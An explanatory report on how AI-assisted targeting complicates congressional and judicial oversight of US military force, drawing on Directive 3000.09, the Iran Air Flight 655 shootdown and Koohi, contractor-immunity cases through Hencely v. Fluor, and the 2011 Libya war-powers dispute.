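# Military AI and the Spread of Decision-Making: How Delegation to Machines Complicates Oversight by Congress and the Courts

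## Who may order force, who checks it, and where machines enter the decision

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of the work of fighting, such as sorting drone footage, matching intelligence reports, proposing targets, steering missiles and, in some weapons, picking what to fire at. Armed forces have automated some of this for decades. American warships of the 1980s carried computers that tracked aircraft and, in certain modes, could fire on them without a further command. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of a programmer's instructions, has since extended automation to the earlier question of which people and buildings a military regards as targets.

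In the United States, Congress and the federal courts check the executive's use of force by asking who decided, when and on what grounds. Software makes those questions harder to answer because engineers, data labelers, vendors, analysts, a commander and an operator may each make part of the decision behind a single strike, some of them years before anyone has seen the target. Some lawyers worry a great deal about this diffusion of decision-making among people, organizations and machines. Others think that secrecy, judicial deference and immunity had weakened oversight of war long before the software existed, and that a commander is responsible for a strike whatever tool helped to plan it.

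### War powers and the tools of Congress

The Constitution splits the power to make war between Congress and the president. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and fund armies (no army appropriation may run longer than two years) and to make rules for the armed forces. Article II makes the president commander in chief. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war, but the delegates of 1787 changed the verb to "declare". According to James Madison's notes, the change was meant to leave the president free to repel sudden attacks. Presidents of both parties have since read their power much more broadly and ordered strikes without asking Congress when they judged the national interest important and the operation too limited to count as "war" under the Constitution.

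Congress tried to recover its share in the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities or into situations where hostilities are clearly imminent. Within 48 hours of sending them without a declaration of war, the president must report to Congress in writing on the reasons, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration. The president must end the use of force within 60 days after that report is submitted or due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation, extended the period by law or cannot meet because of an attack on the United States. A president who certifies that the safety of the troops requires it may take up to 30 more days to withdraw them.

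The 1973 text also let Congress order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. The Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and Congress now relies mainly on joint resolutions, which a president can veto. Every stage of the law depends on the word "hostilities", which Congress did not define and later administrations have read to exclude some remote strikes.

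Congress can also refuse to authorize force, or authorize it against a named enemy and attach limits. It controls money through appropriations acts and through conditions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. It can require regular reports from the Pentagon, question officials in open or closed hearings, and investigate through committees with subpoena power or through its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). On October 14, 2026, the GAO published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The Arizona public radio station KJZZ described the review in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

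Private companies write much of this software, so an investigator often needs their files as well as the Pentagon's. President Trump's Executive Order 14438, of November 20, 2026, makes those files harder for Congress to get. According to *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress*, in the National Law Review, contractors and subcontractors must immediately tell the White House of any congressional request about their work for the executive branch, and must withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. A company that refuses to comply with the order risks losing its contracts. Trump signed the order six weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful", and the federal courts may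 have to decide whether it is.

### What stops a case in court

Someone who sues over a military strike in an American court meets four barriers, usually before any judge looks at the strike itself.

- Standing is the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury, traceable to the defendant, which a court order could remedy. A person who merely fears a future strike may fail it, and so, as a rule, does a member of Congress who complains that the president has ignored the legislature's war powers.
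- The political question doctrine is the rule that courts leave some matters, often in foreign affairs and war, to the elected branches. A judge who applies it dismisses the case without ruling on whether the strike was lawful.
- The state secrets privilege is the government's power to keep evidence out of court because disclosure would harm national security. If the plaintiff cannot prove the case without that evidence, or the government cannot defend itself without it, the judge may end the suit.
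- Sovereign immunity means that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress consented to many injury claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but held back claims that arise in a foreign country, claims over officials' discretionary choices and, under what lawyers call the combatant-activities exception, claims that arise from combat in time of war.

These barriers do not depend on machines. A family whose house an American pilot bombed after aiming by eye in 1970 would have faced the same ones, so a court's refusal to review an AI-assisted strike is not by itself evidence that the AI caused the refusal. Automation could still raise the barriers, for instance by making it harder to trace an injury to one defendant's choice.

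### Autonomous weapons, decision support and Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and reissued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Weapons that an operator can override still count, because the test is whether the weapon needs the operator to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank, so a missile that searches an area for any tank of a given model is autonomous, while one that attacks only a formation an operator has selected is semi-autonomous.

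A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans while a person formally approves the result. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which the Pentagon made a permanent program in March 2026. Such software fits somewhat awkwardly under the directive. A weapon that cues and ranks targets for its operator is semi-autonomous and subject to the directive's testing rules, but the directive does not cover systems "that are not weapon systems." *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon still pictures an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets increasingly makes the lethal choice. The paper proposes defining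 any such software as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator.

The central rule of the directive is that designers must leave the people who command and fire a weapon room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a rule about design. It does not oblige a person to approve each shot. More specific duties surround it:

- Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
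- The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or seek new instructions.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and relevant personnel must be able to audit its technology and data sources.
- Lawyers must review it for consistency with the law of war.

Many autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons for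 urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or mines.

Critics have concentrated on the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 edition a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities from 2012. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted in an annotated copy that the phrase had not changed and had become a centerpiece of the American position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. American diplomats have defended the loose wording, arguing that the right amount of human judgment differs between, say, a torpedo and a missile interceptor. That is a fair point about engineering, but the wording gives an outside reviewer little to measure a weapon against. The directive also binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

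Because the directive is executive policy, not a statute, a president can have it rewritten without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). By early December, the Pentagon had published no new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

### One target through the kill chain

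Military officers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. In a hypothetical case where an American decision-support system identifies a warehouse as a possible enemy missile store, a person or a machine makes a decision about the warehouse at nine points in that sequence.

1. Design. Years before the war, a company's engineers and a Pentagon program office fix what the software will look for and what it will display, for instance whether an analyst sees only a score or also the age of the satellite image behind it.
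2. Training data. Analysts, some of them a contractor's employees, label thousands of pictures as missile stores or ordinary buildings. If they include no grain depots with thick walls, the program may later take a grain depot for a bunker.
3. Threshold. Someone sets the score above which the software will put a building in front of an analyst.
4. Rules of engagement. The president, the secretary of defense and senior commanders, with their lawyers, decide which kinds of target the force may attack and how much expected civilian harm sends a strike to a higher officer.
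5. Detection and ranking. The software processes last night's images, scores the warehouse at 0.91 and places it fourteenth on a list. Nobody chose that number. It follows from the earlier choices and the new pictures.
6. Target list. Analysts compare the warehouse with other intelligence and with the list of protected sites, estimate the civilian harm and nominate it for attack.
7. Human approval. A commander accepts the nomination, after an hour's study or after twenty seconds. The formal act is the same.
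8. Launch. A crew or an operator releases the weapon. With an autonomous weapon the final choice of target moves to this point, since the weapon selects what it hits after launch.
9. Assessment. Analysts, or more software, judge what the weapon hit, and their verdict may become training data for the next version.

The threshold for flagging a building can matter more than the approval, even though it looks like a technical detail. Suppose the software scans 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are missile stores. At a low threshold, it finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900, or 99 buildings. The analysts receive 189 candidates, and more than half are wrong. At a higher threshold, it finds only 70 of the missile stores but wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of the other buildings, or about 10. The analysts then receive about 80 candidates, and seven out of eight are right.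 Whoever chose the threshold decided how many harmless buildings would be proposed as targets, and left later reviewers to catch the mistakes, perhaps in a hurry.

People make the decision on the warehouse in stages. They settle the first four points before anyone is considering an attack, when there are no hostilities to report and no victim who could sue. For its review, the GAO surveyed ten officials, one for each project. According to KJZZ, four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, so the figures cannot establish how common such gaps are. But the review shows that Congress's auditors can examine design choices while there is still time to change them.

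The decision also spreads across people and companies. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes agreements from late 2024: Anthropic supplied its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon's cloud service, Meta worked with Scale AI, and OpenAI partnered with the weapons maker Anduril. One recommendation may therefore rely on one firm's model, another's interface and a third's servers. CSIS found that each military service was building its own command software on top of Maven or beside it, and that each drone manufacturer was shipping separate control software. An investigator who wanted the whole history of the warehouse would have to collect it from all of these companies and services.

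Decisions about force were already divided over time and among many people in the Second World War, when bomber offensives involved weapon designers, photo interpreters and target committees. Dividing them between people and machines is newer, at least on the present scale. People tend to accept a computer's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Erskine and Miller worry that people who mistake fluent software for a reasoning agent will defer to it even more, and that leaders may then feel "off the moral hook". They write about the decision to go to war, in which machines could play a part by advising leaders or through automated self-defense, where a system's response might itself start a conflict.

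The Pentagon expects AI to play a larger role in choosing targets. Its targeting doctrine, which it revised in April 2026 without publishing the text, describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the statement is compatible with the doctrine's description of a possible future.

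### Two accounts of who decided

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, makes the fullest case that delegation to machines hides who decided. She summarized it in *The Double Black Box*, an essay for Just Security, and developed it in a 2025 book of the same name. She argues that national security is already a black box because the executive classifies most of what it does, congressional committees have small staffs and limited expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. AI adds a second black box because its users, and often its programmers, cannot tell why it produced a given recommendation. When national security officials use AI, overseers have to get through both layers, and the officials cannot fully explain their own decisions either.

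Deeks argues that AI makes it even harder for overseers to detect unlawful acts, judge whether a policy was sensible, determine who was at fault when it went wrong, and make the executive give reasons. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, described the practical effects in her review of the book, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had or whether it contributed to civilian deaths, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel herself added that duties to notify Congress, such as the 48-hour report, are designed for separate, identifiable actions, whereas command software may run around the clock. She also criticized Directive 3000.09 for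 leaving unclear who would be held responsible if an autonomous weapon caused harm that violates the laws of war.

The diagnosis is persuasive about what outsiders cannot see. How much AI adds to the problem is less clear, because the secrecy came first and Deeks presents AI as compounding it. Even perfectly transparent software would not make Congress more willing to oversee its use. Patel, following Deeks, observed that members of both parties regard AI as essential to competition with China and may have little appetite for oversight.

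American commanders and many military lawyers start from the chain of command, and hold that a commander remains responsible whatever the tool. The revised targeting doctrine, as NDTV quoted it, makes commanders "responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" within their area and for adherence to the law of war, regardless of any automated aid. NATO's principles for military AI likewise require "clear human responsibility", as The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, noted in a comparison of allied policies. On this view the warehouse presents no puzzle. An officer who bombs the wrong building on the strength of a bad scouting report has always had to answer for the order, and a bad score from a computer is no different. (The June 2026 memorandum is weaker support than it looks. Its sentence on the accountability of commanders concerns privacy and civil liberties, and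 does not mention targeting.)

Supporters add that machines can leave better records than people do. A targeting system can log every image, score and alteration, and how many seconds an officer spent on the approval screen, whereas an older headquarters left radio traffic and memories that faded. Some targeting experts also hope software will reduce errors, for example by checking each proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine.

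This position has two weaknesses. First, a commander who is responsible under doctrine may not be liable in law. Legal command responsibility applies to a commander who knew or had reason to know of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Software is not a subordinate and commits no crimes, and an officer who reasonably trusted a tested system may meet none of the conditions for blame. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody meets those conditions for a harm, although people built, fielded and used the system that caused it. Second, a log helps only those who are allowed to read it. The current doctrine that makes commanders responsible is unpublished, and the public can consult only the outdated 2018 edition.

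Both accounts may be true, since one concerns who answers for a strike and the other who can find out what happened. Telling them apart in a particular case requires knowing whether there was an identifiable commander, whether a record existed, and who outside the military obtained it. If a court declined to hear the case even though everyone knew the commander's name, the machine was not the obstacle. If a full record existed but was classified, the obstacle was secrecy. Delegation to machines is itself to blame only if a determined investigator with full access still could not establish who chose the target, or why.

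## Iran Air Flight 655: a court refuses to examine an automated combat system

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose computers tracked aircraft by radar, displayed them to the crew and guided the ship's missiles. Outsiders learned far more about the decision to fire than they usually do about a military strike. They knew the captain's name, the computers had recorded the flight second by second, and the Pentagon published a censored version of its investigation within seven weeks. But no American court judged whether the crew or the makers of Aegis were at fault.

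### Seven minutes

The US Navy was in the Gulf to protect Kuwaiti oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987, American commanders stressed to captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. Shortly before July 3, 1988, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and American intelligence warned of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend.

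The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reconstructed the flight from the ship's tapes and the crew's testimony. In local time, it went as follows:

- 10:17. Aegis detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. An operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy", the label that standing guidance prescribed for every aircraft coming from Iran.
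- 10:20. The identification supervisor saw a military transponder code on a separate indicator and announced a possible F-14. Another operator tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain.
- 10:21. The air-warfare officer beside the captain told the task force commander, who was on another ship, that the *Vincennes* would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but ordered a warning first. He had no usable data link with which to check the identification. Someone in the *Vincennes*'s combat center called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard.
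- 10:22. The aircraft passed the 20-mile point. Captain Will Rogers III held his fire.
- 10:23. The petty officer who coordinated tactical information began to report that the aircraft was losing altitude.
- 10:24. Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship.

Rogers had known of a possible threat from the air for about four minutes, and he spent most of that time concentrating on the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, who reviewed Fogarty's work, estimated that the captain had less than a minute to make his final decision. The crew had radioed repeated warnings without making clear which aircraft they meant. The investigators thought the pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.

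### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

After the shootdown, a courier took the ship's tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia. The data contradicted the crew's account of almost every detail that had made the aircraft look hostile.

| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet | About 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | Climbing since takeoff | Descending |
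| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | One code, of a type that civilian and military aircraft both use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |

The equipment was partly responsible for the transponder error. A transponder is a radio that answers a query with a code, and the supervisor's indicator accepted answers only from a particular area. When he selected the airliner at takeoff, that area was around Bandar Abbas. It did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Department of Defense investigators concluded that he had probably picked up a signal from a military plane on the ground, with the help of unusual atmospheric conditions. Aegis never attached the military code to Flight 655.

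The altitude error is harder to explain, because the petty officer's screen would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused range with altitude. Navy medical experts suggested that under stress he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The air-warfare officer then passed the report to Rogers without looking at the readout in front of him. The officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The crew trusted one another over the computer, which is the reverse of automation bias. Aboard the frigate USS *Sides*, 18 miles away and without Aegis, two sailors judged the aircraft to be an airliner carrying pilgrims, and the captain did not consider it a threat.

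Fogarty wrote that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* had already reported leaked findings to the same effect. But designers and planners had made some of the choices that shaped the mistake. The large screens did not show altitude, so officers had to look for it on a small readout during a battle. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for displays that would put vital data on the large screen and explored whether they could show that an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending".

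The guidance on labels may have mattered even more. Crowe argued that without the F-14 report the crew would still have treated the aircraft as a presumed enemy and would probably have acted the same way. If he was right, whoever wrote the guidance had already made part of the decision. Crist ordered his staff to correct the guidance.

### The Pentagon's verdict and what Congress learned

The tapes also showed errors in the government's first account. Crowe had told the public that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims.

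The senior officers disagreed about blame. Fogarty recommended no discipline, but Crist censured one officer, whose name the public version conceals. Crist thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive and advised withdrawing the censure. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci took Crowe's advice, and nobody was punished. Carlucci promised new displays and psychological tests for Aegis operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

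Congress relied largely on the Pentagon's account. The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on the investigation in September 1988, and a House panel heard psychologists testify that autumn about how people make decisions under stress. Congress returned to the case in 1992, after journalists reported that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters when it fired. The ship's crew had said in radio warnings that it was in international waters. Justice Department briefs to the International Court of Justice, where Iran had sued, confirmed the journalists' account. Crowe, by then retired, told the House Armed Services Committee that there had been no cover-up. Whether or not he was right, the complexity of Aegis did not cause the delay in establishing where the ship had been, since a ship's position is a simple fact for a navy to report.

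The machine's record was also incomplete. Technicians could reconstruct which buttons many of the operators had pressed, but they could not extract the data for the consoles of Rogers, his air-warfare officer and the tactical action officer. The tapes therefore showed what information was in the system, but investigators had to rely on testimony for what the three most important officers had looked at.

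### *Koohi v. United States*

Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States for operating the *Vincennes* negligently, and several companies, including General Electric and RCA, for defects in the design of Aegis. They argued that the negligence and the defects had led the crew to mistake an airliner for a fighter. A federal district court in California dismissed the suit, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

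The government first argued that the case raised a political question. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, writing for the majority, disagreed. He relied on *The Paquete Habana* (1900), in which the Supreme Court reviewed the Navy's wartime seizure of two Spanish fishing boats and ordered the government to return them. Reinhardt reasoned that if judges could decide whether that seizure was justified, they could also hear a claim by enemy civilians over an airliner. He also gave weight to the fact that the families sought damages, which do not require a judge to supervise a military operation, as an injunction might. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed with the result but would have held, if necessary, that courts should not review how a captain fought in the heat of battle.

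So the court had the power to hear the case, but the Federal Tort Claims Act has a combatant-activities exception, which covers "any claim arising out of combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". The families also invoked the Public Vessels Act, which allows suits over government ships and contains no such exception. The judges read the exception into that act too, reasoning that it mentions naval forces and would otherwise give them almost no protection.

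The judges then had to decide whether July 1988 was a "time of war", because Congress had not declared war. The Ninth Circuit held that a declaration was unnecessary when the executive had deliberately sent American forces into an organized series of hostile encounters, on a significant scale, with another nation's military. A president can therefore trigger the exception without a vote in Congress.

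Reinhardt gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted this immunity. First, fear of lawsuits makes people careful, and Congress did not want sailors to hesitate in combat. Second, war harms huge numbers of innocent people, and it would make little sense to compensate only those hurt through carelessness. Third, few Americans would want to punish servicemembers for acting to save their own lives.

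The resulting rule covers tracking and identifying an aircraft as well as firing at it. It applies whether commanders choose their targets wisely or foolishly and whether their missiles are "smart" or dumb. A court that follows *Koohi* has no reason to ask how a targeting system works, because the answer could not change the outcome.

The companies could not claim sovereign immunity, which belongs to the government. But the court held that the claims against them were preempted, meaning that federal law displaced the law the families relied on. It reasoned that armed forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people against whom they direct force in wartime, and that a suit against the companies would create such a duty indirectly. The families therefore never got a trial on whether a better screen would have saved Flight 655.

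In 1996, the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice and agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability. No judge had weighed the tapes against the testimony. Better logging would not have helped the families, because immunity barred their suit against the government regardless of what the logs showed. The captain who gave the order to fire was also identifiable. The spread of the decision across people and machines mattered mainly to the claim against the manufacturers, which would have required a court to separate the crew's mistakes from the designers'.

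### How the immunity of contractors grew

The Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, issued six days before the *Vincennes* fired, laid the basis for protecting the manufacturers. A Marine helicopter pilot had survived a crash into the sea but drowned because his escape hatch opened outward and he could not push it open. His father sued the manufacturer under Virginia law. The Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. The rule was meant to protect choices that officials had made. If a company could be sued for building what the Pentagon ordered, it would pass the cost back to the Pentagon.

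Lower courts then extended the protection from design to conduct in war zones. In the D.C. Circuit's *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), Iraqis alleged that contractors' employees had taken part in abusing them or their relatives at Abu Ghraib prison, where Titan supplied interpreters and CACI supplied interrogators. The majority cited *Koohi* and held that "battle-field preemption" barred injury claims over the wartime work of a service contractor "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority".

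This rule favored companies that stayed close to the fighting, as makers of complex weapons often do. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, a 2018 book chapter, describes companies that test, upgrade and maintain automated weapons long after delivering them, and notes that Lockheed Martin had served for forty years as the Navy's engineering agent for Aegis. Under *Saleh*, a company whose engineers worked beside the operators would have had a stronger claim to immunity than one whose involvement ended when it delivered the software.

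The case for protecting contractors is serious. The D.C. Circuit majority predicted that in these suits companies and the military would blame each other, soldiers would be called away to testify, and judges would probe wartime policy. Fifty states and the District of Columbia might each apply different rules to the same battlefield. Companies might refuse dangerous work or charge more for it. The government can also punish a bad contractor through criminal charges or the contract itself, and victims may seek payment under the Foreign Claims Act, which lets the military compensate people abroad.

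However, Congress expressly excluded contractors from the Tort Claims Act's definition of a federal agency. Judge Merrick Garland similarly argued in his *Saleh* dissent that the defendants were neither soldiers nor government employees, and that no law or precedent barred the suit (extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Opinion in Saleh v. Titan Corp. and CACI International*). The other remedies may also go unused. By the majority's account, the government had brought neither criminal charges nor contract claims against the companies or their staff over Abu Ghraib.

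The reasons given in *Koohi* are also strong for a captain with less than a minute to protect his crew, but much weaker for an engineer with months to decide whether altitude belongs on the main screen. The prospect of a lawsuit might usefully make that engineer more careful. Defenders of immunity can answer that officials, not engineers, should balance safety against fighting power, and that the Navy promised, without a court order, to improve its displays.

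### *Hencely v. Fluor* and the makers of targeting software

The Supreme Court rejected the broad version of contractor immunity in 2026. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was permanently injured in 2016 when Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan employee of the contractor Fluor, set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield. An Army investigation blamed Fluor for failing to supervise Nayeb as its contract required. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law, and the Fourth Circuit ruled against him on a theory much like the one in *Saleh*.

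The Supreme Court heard *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026) in November 2025 and decided it on April 22, 2026. By six votes to three, it set aside the Fourth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that "no provision of the Constitution and no federal statute" justified blocking the suit (quoted in Reason, 2026). *Boyle* did not cover Fluor's alleged conduct because it protects a contractor for following the government's instructions, which Fluor had allegedly violated.

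Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, and that a court would end up judging the Army's reasons for employing Afghans on its bases. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor … Are Not Preempted* (2026) concludes that the ruling also overturned the tests used by the D.C. and Third Circuits. *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the change as a move from a blanket rule to an inquiry into the specific conduct.

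*Hencely* did not involve software, and its effect on companies that supply targeting systems is still uncertain. The old question was how closely a company worked with the military. Courts must now ask whether the government required or authorized the particular thing that went wrong. Consider the software that flagged a warehouse as a missile store because its score passed a threshold:

- If the Pentagon set the threshold and the company built the system accordingly, the choice was the government's. The company is probably safe, provided it disclosed the dangers it knew about.
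- If the company lowered the threshold in an update without permission, or skipped tests that its contract required, it looks more like Fluor and a suit could go ahead.
- If the contract demanded only a certain accuracy and left the company to choose the training data and the threshold, the outcome is hard to predict. It is not obvious that a required accuracy rate counts as a "reasonably precise" specification. The company would reply that the Pentagon had tested and accepted the product.

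The third arrangement may be common, because nobody can specify in advance everything a machine-learning system will do. Even the *Saleh* majority accepted that the immunity it recognized would not cover a contractor whose contract specifies only results, not methods.

A supplier such as Palantir, which denies that its software was at fault in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, could also argue in its defense that an officer approved the target. That approval makes the strike the military's decision, but it does not necessarily turn every earlier choice by the company into the military's choice. A court would have to trace the error back through the kill chain, an inquiry the *Koohi* court avoided. The proposed forms of liability without fault would spare victims some of that work.

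Foreign victims face further difficulties. *Hencely* did not change the government's own immunity, so the relatives of the people on Flight 655 still could not sue the Navy. Their claim against the makers of Aegis would be stronger than in 1992, but a court might still hold that a weapons maker owes no duty of care to people in the line of fire. That question did not arise in *Hencely*, where the plaintiff was an American soldier injured on his own base. The relatives would also need evidence. Hencely could rely on an Army investigation that found failures by the contractor, but the family of someone killed in an AI-assisted strike may have no such document unless the military releases one.

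Congress could settle much of this by statute. The Congressional Research Service lists options ranging from restoring broad immunity to removing contractors from the combatant-activities exception. A middle option would protect a company when it followed specific government directions but let it be sued over its own choices. For targeting software, that would give both the Pentagon and its suppliers a reason to record who chose the threshold before anyone used it.

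## Libya, the boat strikes and Iran: when remote force counts as "hostilities"

The Ninth Circuit held that the fighting in the Persian Gulf in 1988 took place in a "time of war", so the families of Flight 655 could not sue. Yet the Reagan administration had decided that the same naval mission fell outside the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, which applies only to "hostilities", and so did not need a vote in Congress.

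Because Congress never defined "hostilities", presidents can argue that some uses of force don't count. Officials argued this about Libya in 2011 and about the strikes on alleged drug boats that began in 2025, partly on the grounds that few or no Americans were in danger. If they were right, a president might fight indefinitely with autonomous weapons without asking Congress. The 2026 war with Iran raises doubt about how much the definition matters, since the fighting was plainly hostilities and Congress still did not stop it.

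### Four limits in Libya

On March 19, 2011, the United States joined a bombing campaign against the forces of Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, who had promised his opponents "no mercy". The United Nations Security Council had authorized force to protect civilians, but Congress had not. President Obama reported the operation to Congress within 48 hours. In early April, after NATO took command, American forces moved into a supporting role, mostly intelligence and refueling, though they still attacked air defenses and fired at other targets from Predator drones. The strikes continued after the 60-day limit expired on May 20.

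Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended that decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Libya and War Powers* (2011). Koh borrowed a working definition from a letter that two executive-branch lawyers had sent Congress in 1975. They took "hostilities" to mean that American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". He then argued that four features, taken together, kept Libya outside the 60-day rule:

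- The mission was limited. American forces supported a NATO operation to protect civilians.
- The exposure of American forces was limited. They had suffered no casualties and were not exchanging fire with the enemy.
- The risk of escalation was limited, because the United States had no troops on the ground.
- The means were limited. The United States had flown a quarter of all sorties and a tenth of those that fired missiles, as Koh told senators according to Government Executive's *Senators, administration clash over Libya operations* (2011).

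Koh told the committee that if any of the four features were missing, lawyers would have to redo the analysis, which made his argument fairly narrow. But he also claimed that Congress in 1973 had worried mainly about the safety of American troops, citing the text's reference to introducing the armed forces "into hostilities". He denied that this was indifference to other people's lives. Still, none of the four features depends directly on how many people the strikes kill.

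Koh's precedents had little to do with remote weapons. He cited the Reagan administration's denial that American forces were in hostilities in Lebanon in 1983, where attackers had killed four marines and wounded several dozen. He also cited the Persian Gulf mission of 1987 and 1988, which led to repeated combat with Iran. If the law did not cover those cases, it was hard to see how it could cover Libya, but a critic could equally conclude that Reagan had broken the law.

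Obama sided with Koh against the advice of Attorney General Eric Holder, the Pentagon's general counsel and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions presidents rarely disregard, The American Prospect reported. The committee had invited the overruled lawyers to its hearing, but they declined to appear, according to emptywheel's blog post *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing*, so senators could not question them.

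Outside critics criticized the definition. The law professor Robert Chesney, in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR* (2011), thought Koh was struggling with the argument that an armed conflict necessarily involves hostilities. The House committee report on the 1973 law supports that argument, explaining that the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered the new word broader, and that it extends to "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired". Koh replied that the report gave no clear direction on what either term meant. Common Dreams (2011) reported that Louis Fisher, a war powers specialist who testified after Koh, also rejected the idea that the Security Council or NATO could take Congress's place in authorizing a president to use force.

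The Foreign Relations Committee approved a text declaring that the Libya operations, including "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles", were hostilities, but it never became law. The House neither authorized the operation nor ended it. On June 3, it rejected a resolution to withdraw within 15 days, 148 to 265, and rebuked Obama for failing to give a compelling rationale, 268 to 145. On June 24, it refused to authorize the operation, 123 to 295, or to restrict its funding, 180 to 230. The campaign ended in October after Qaddafi's death.

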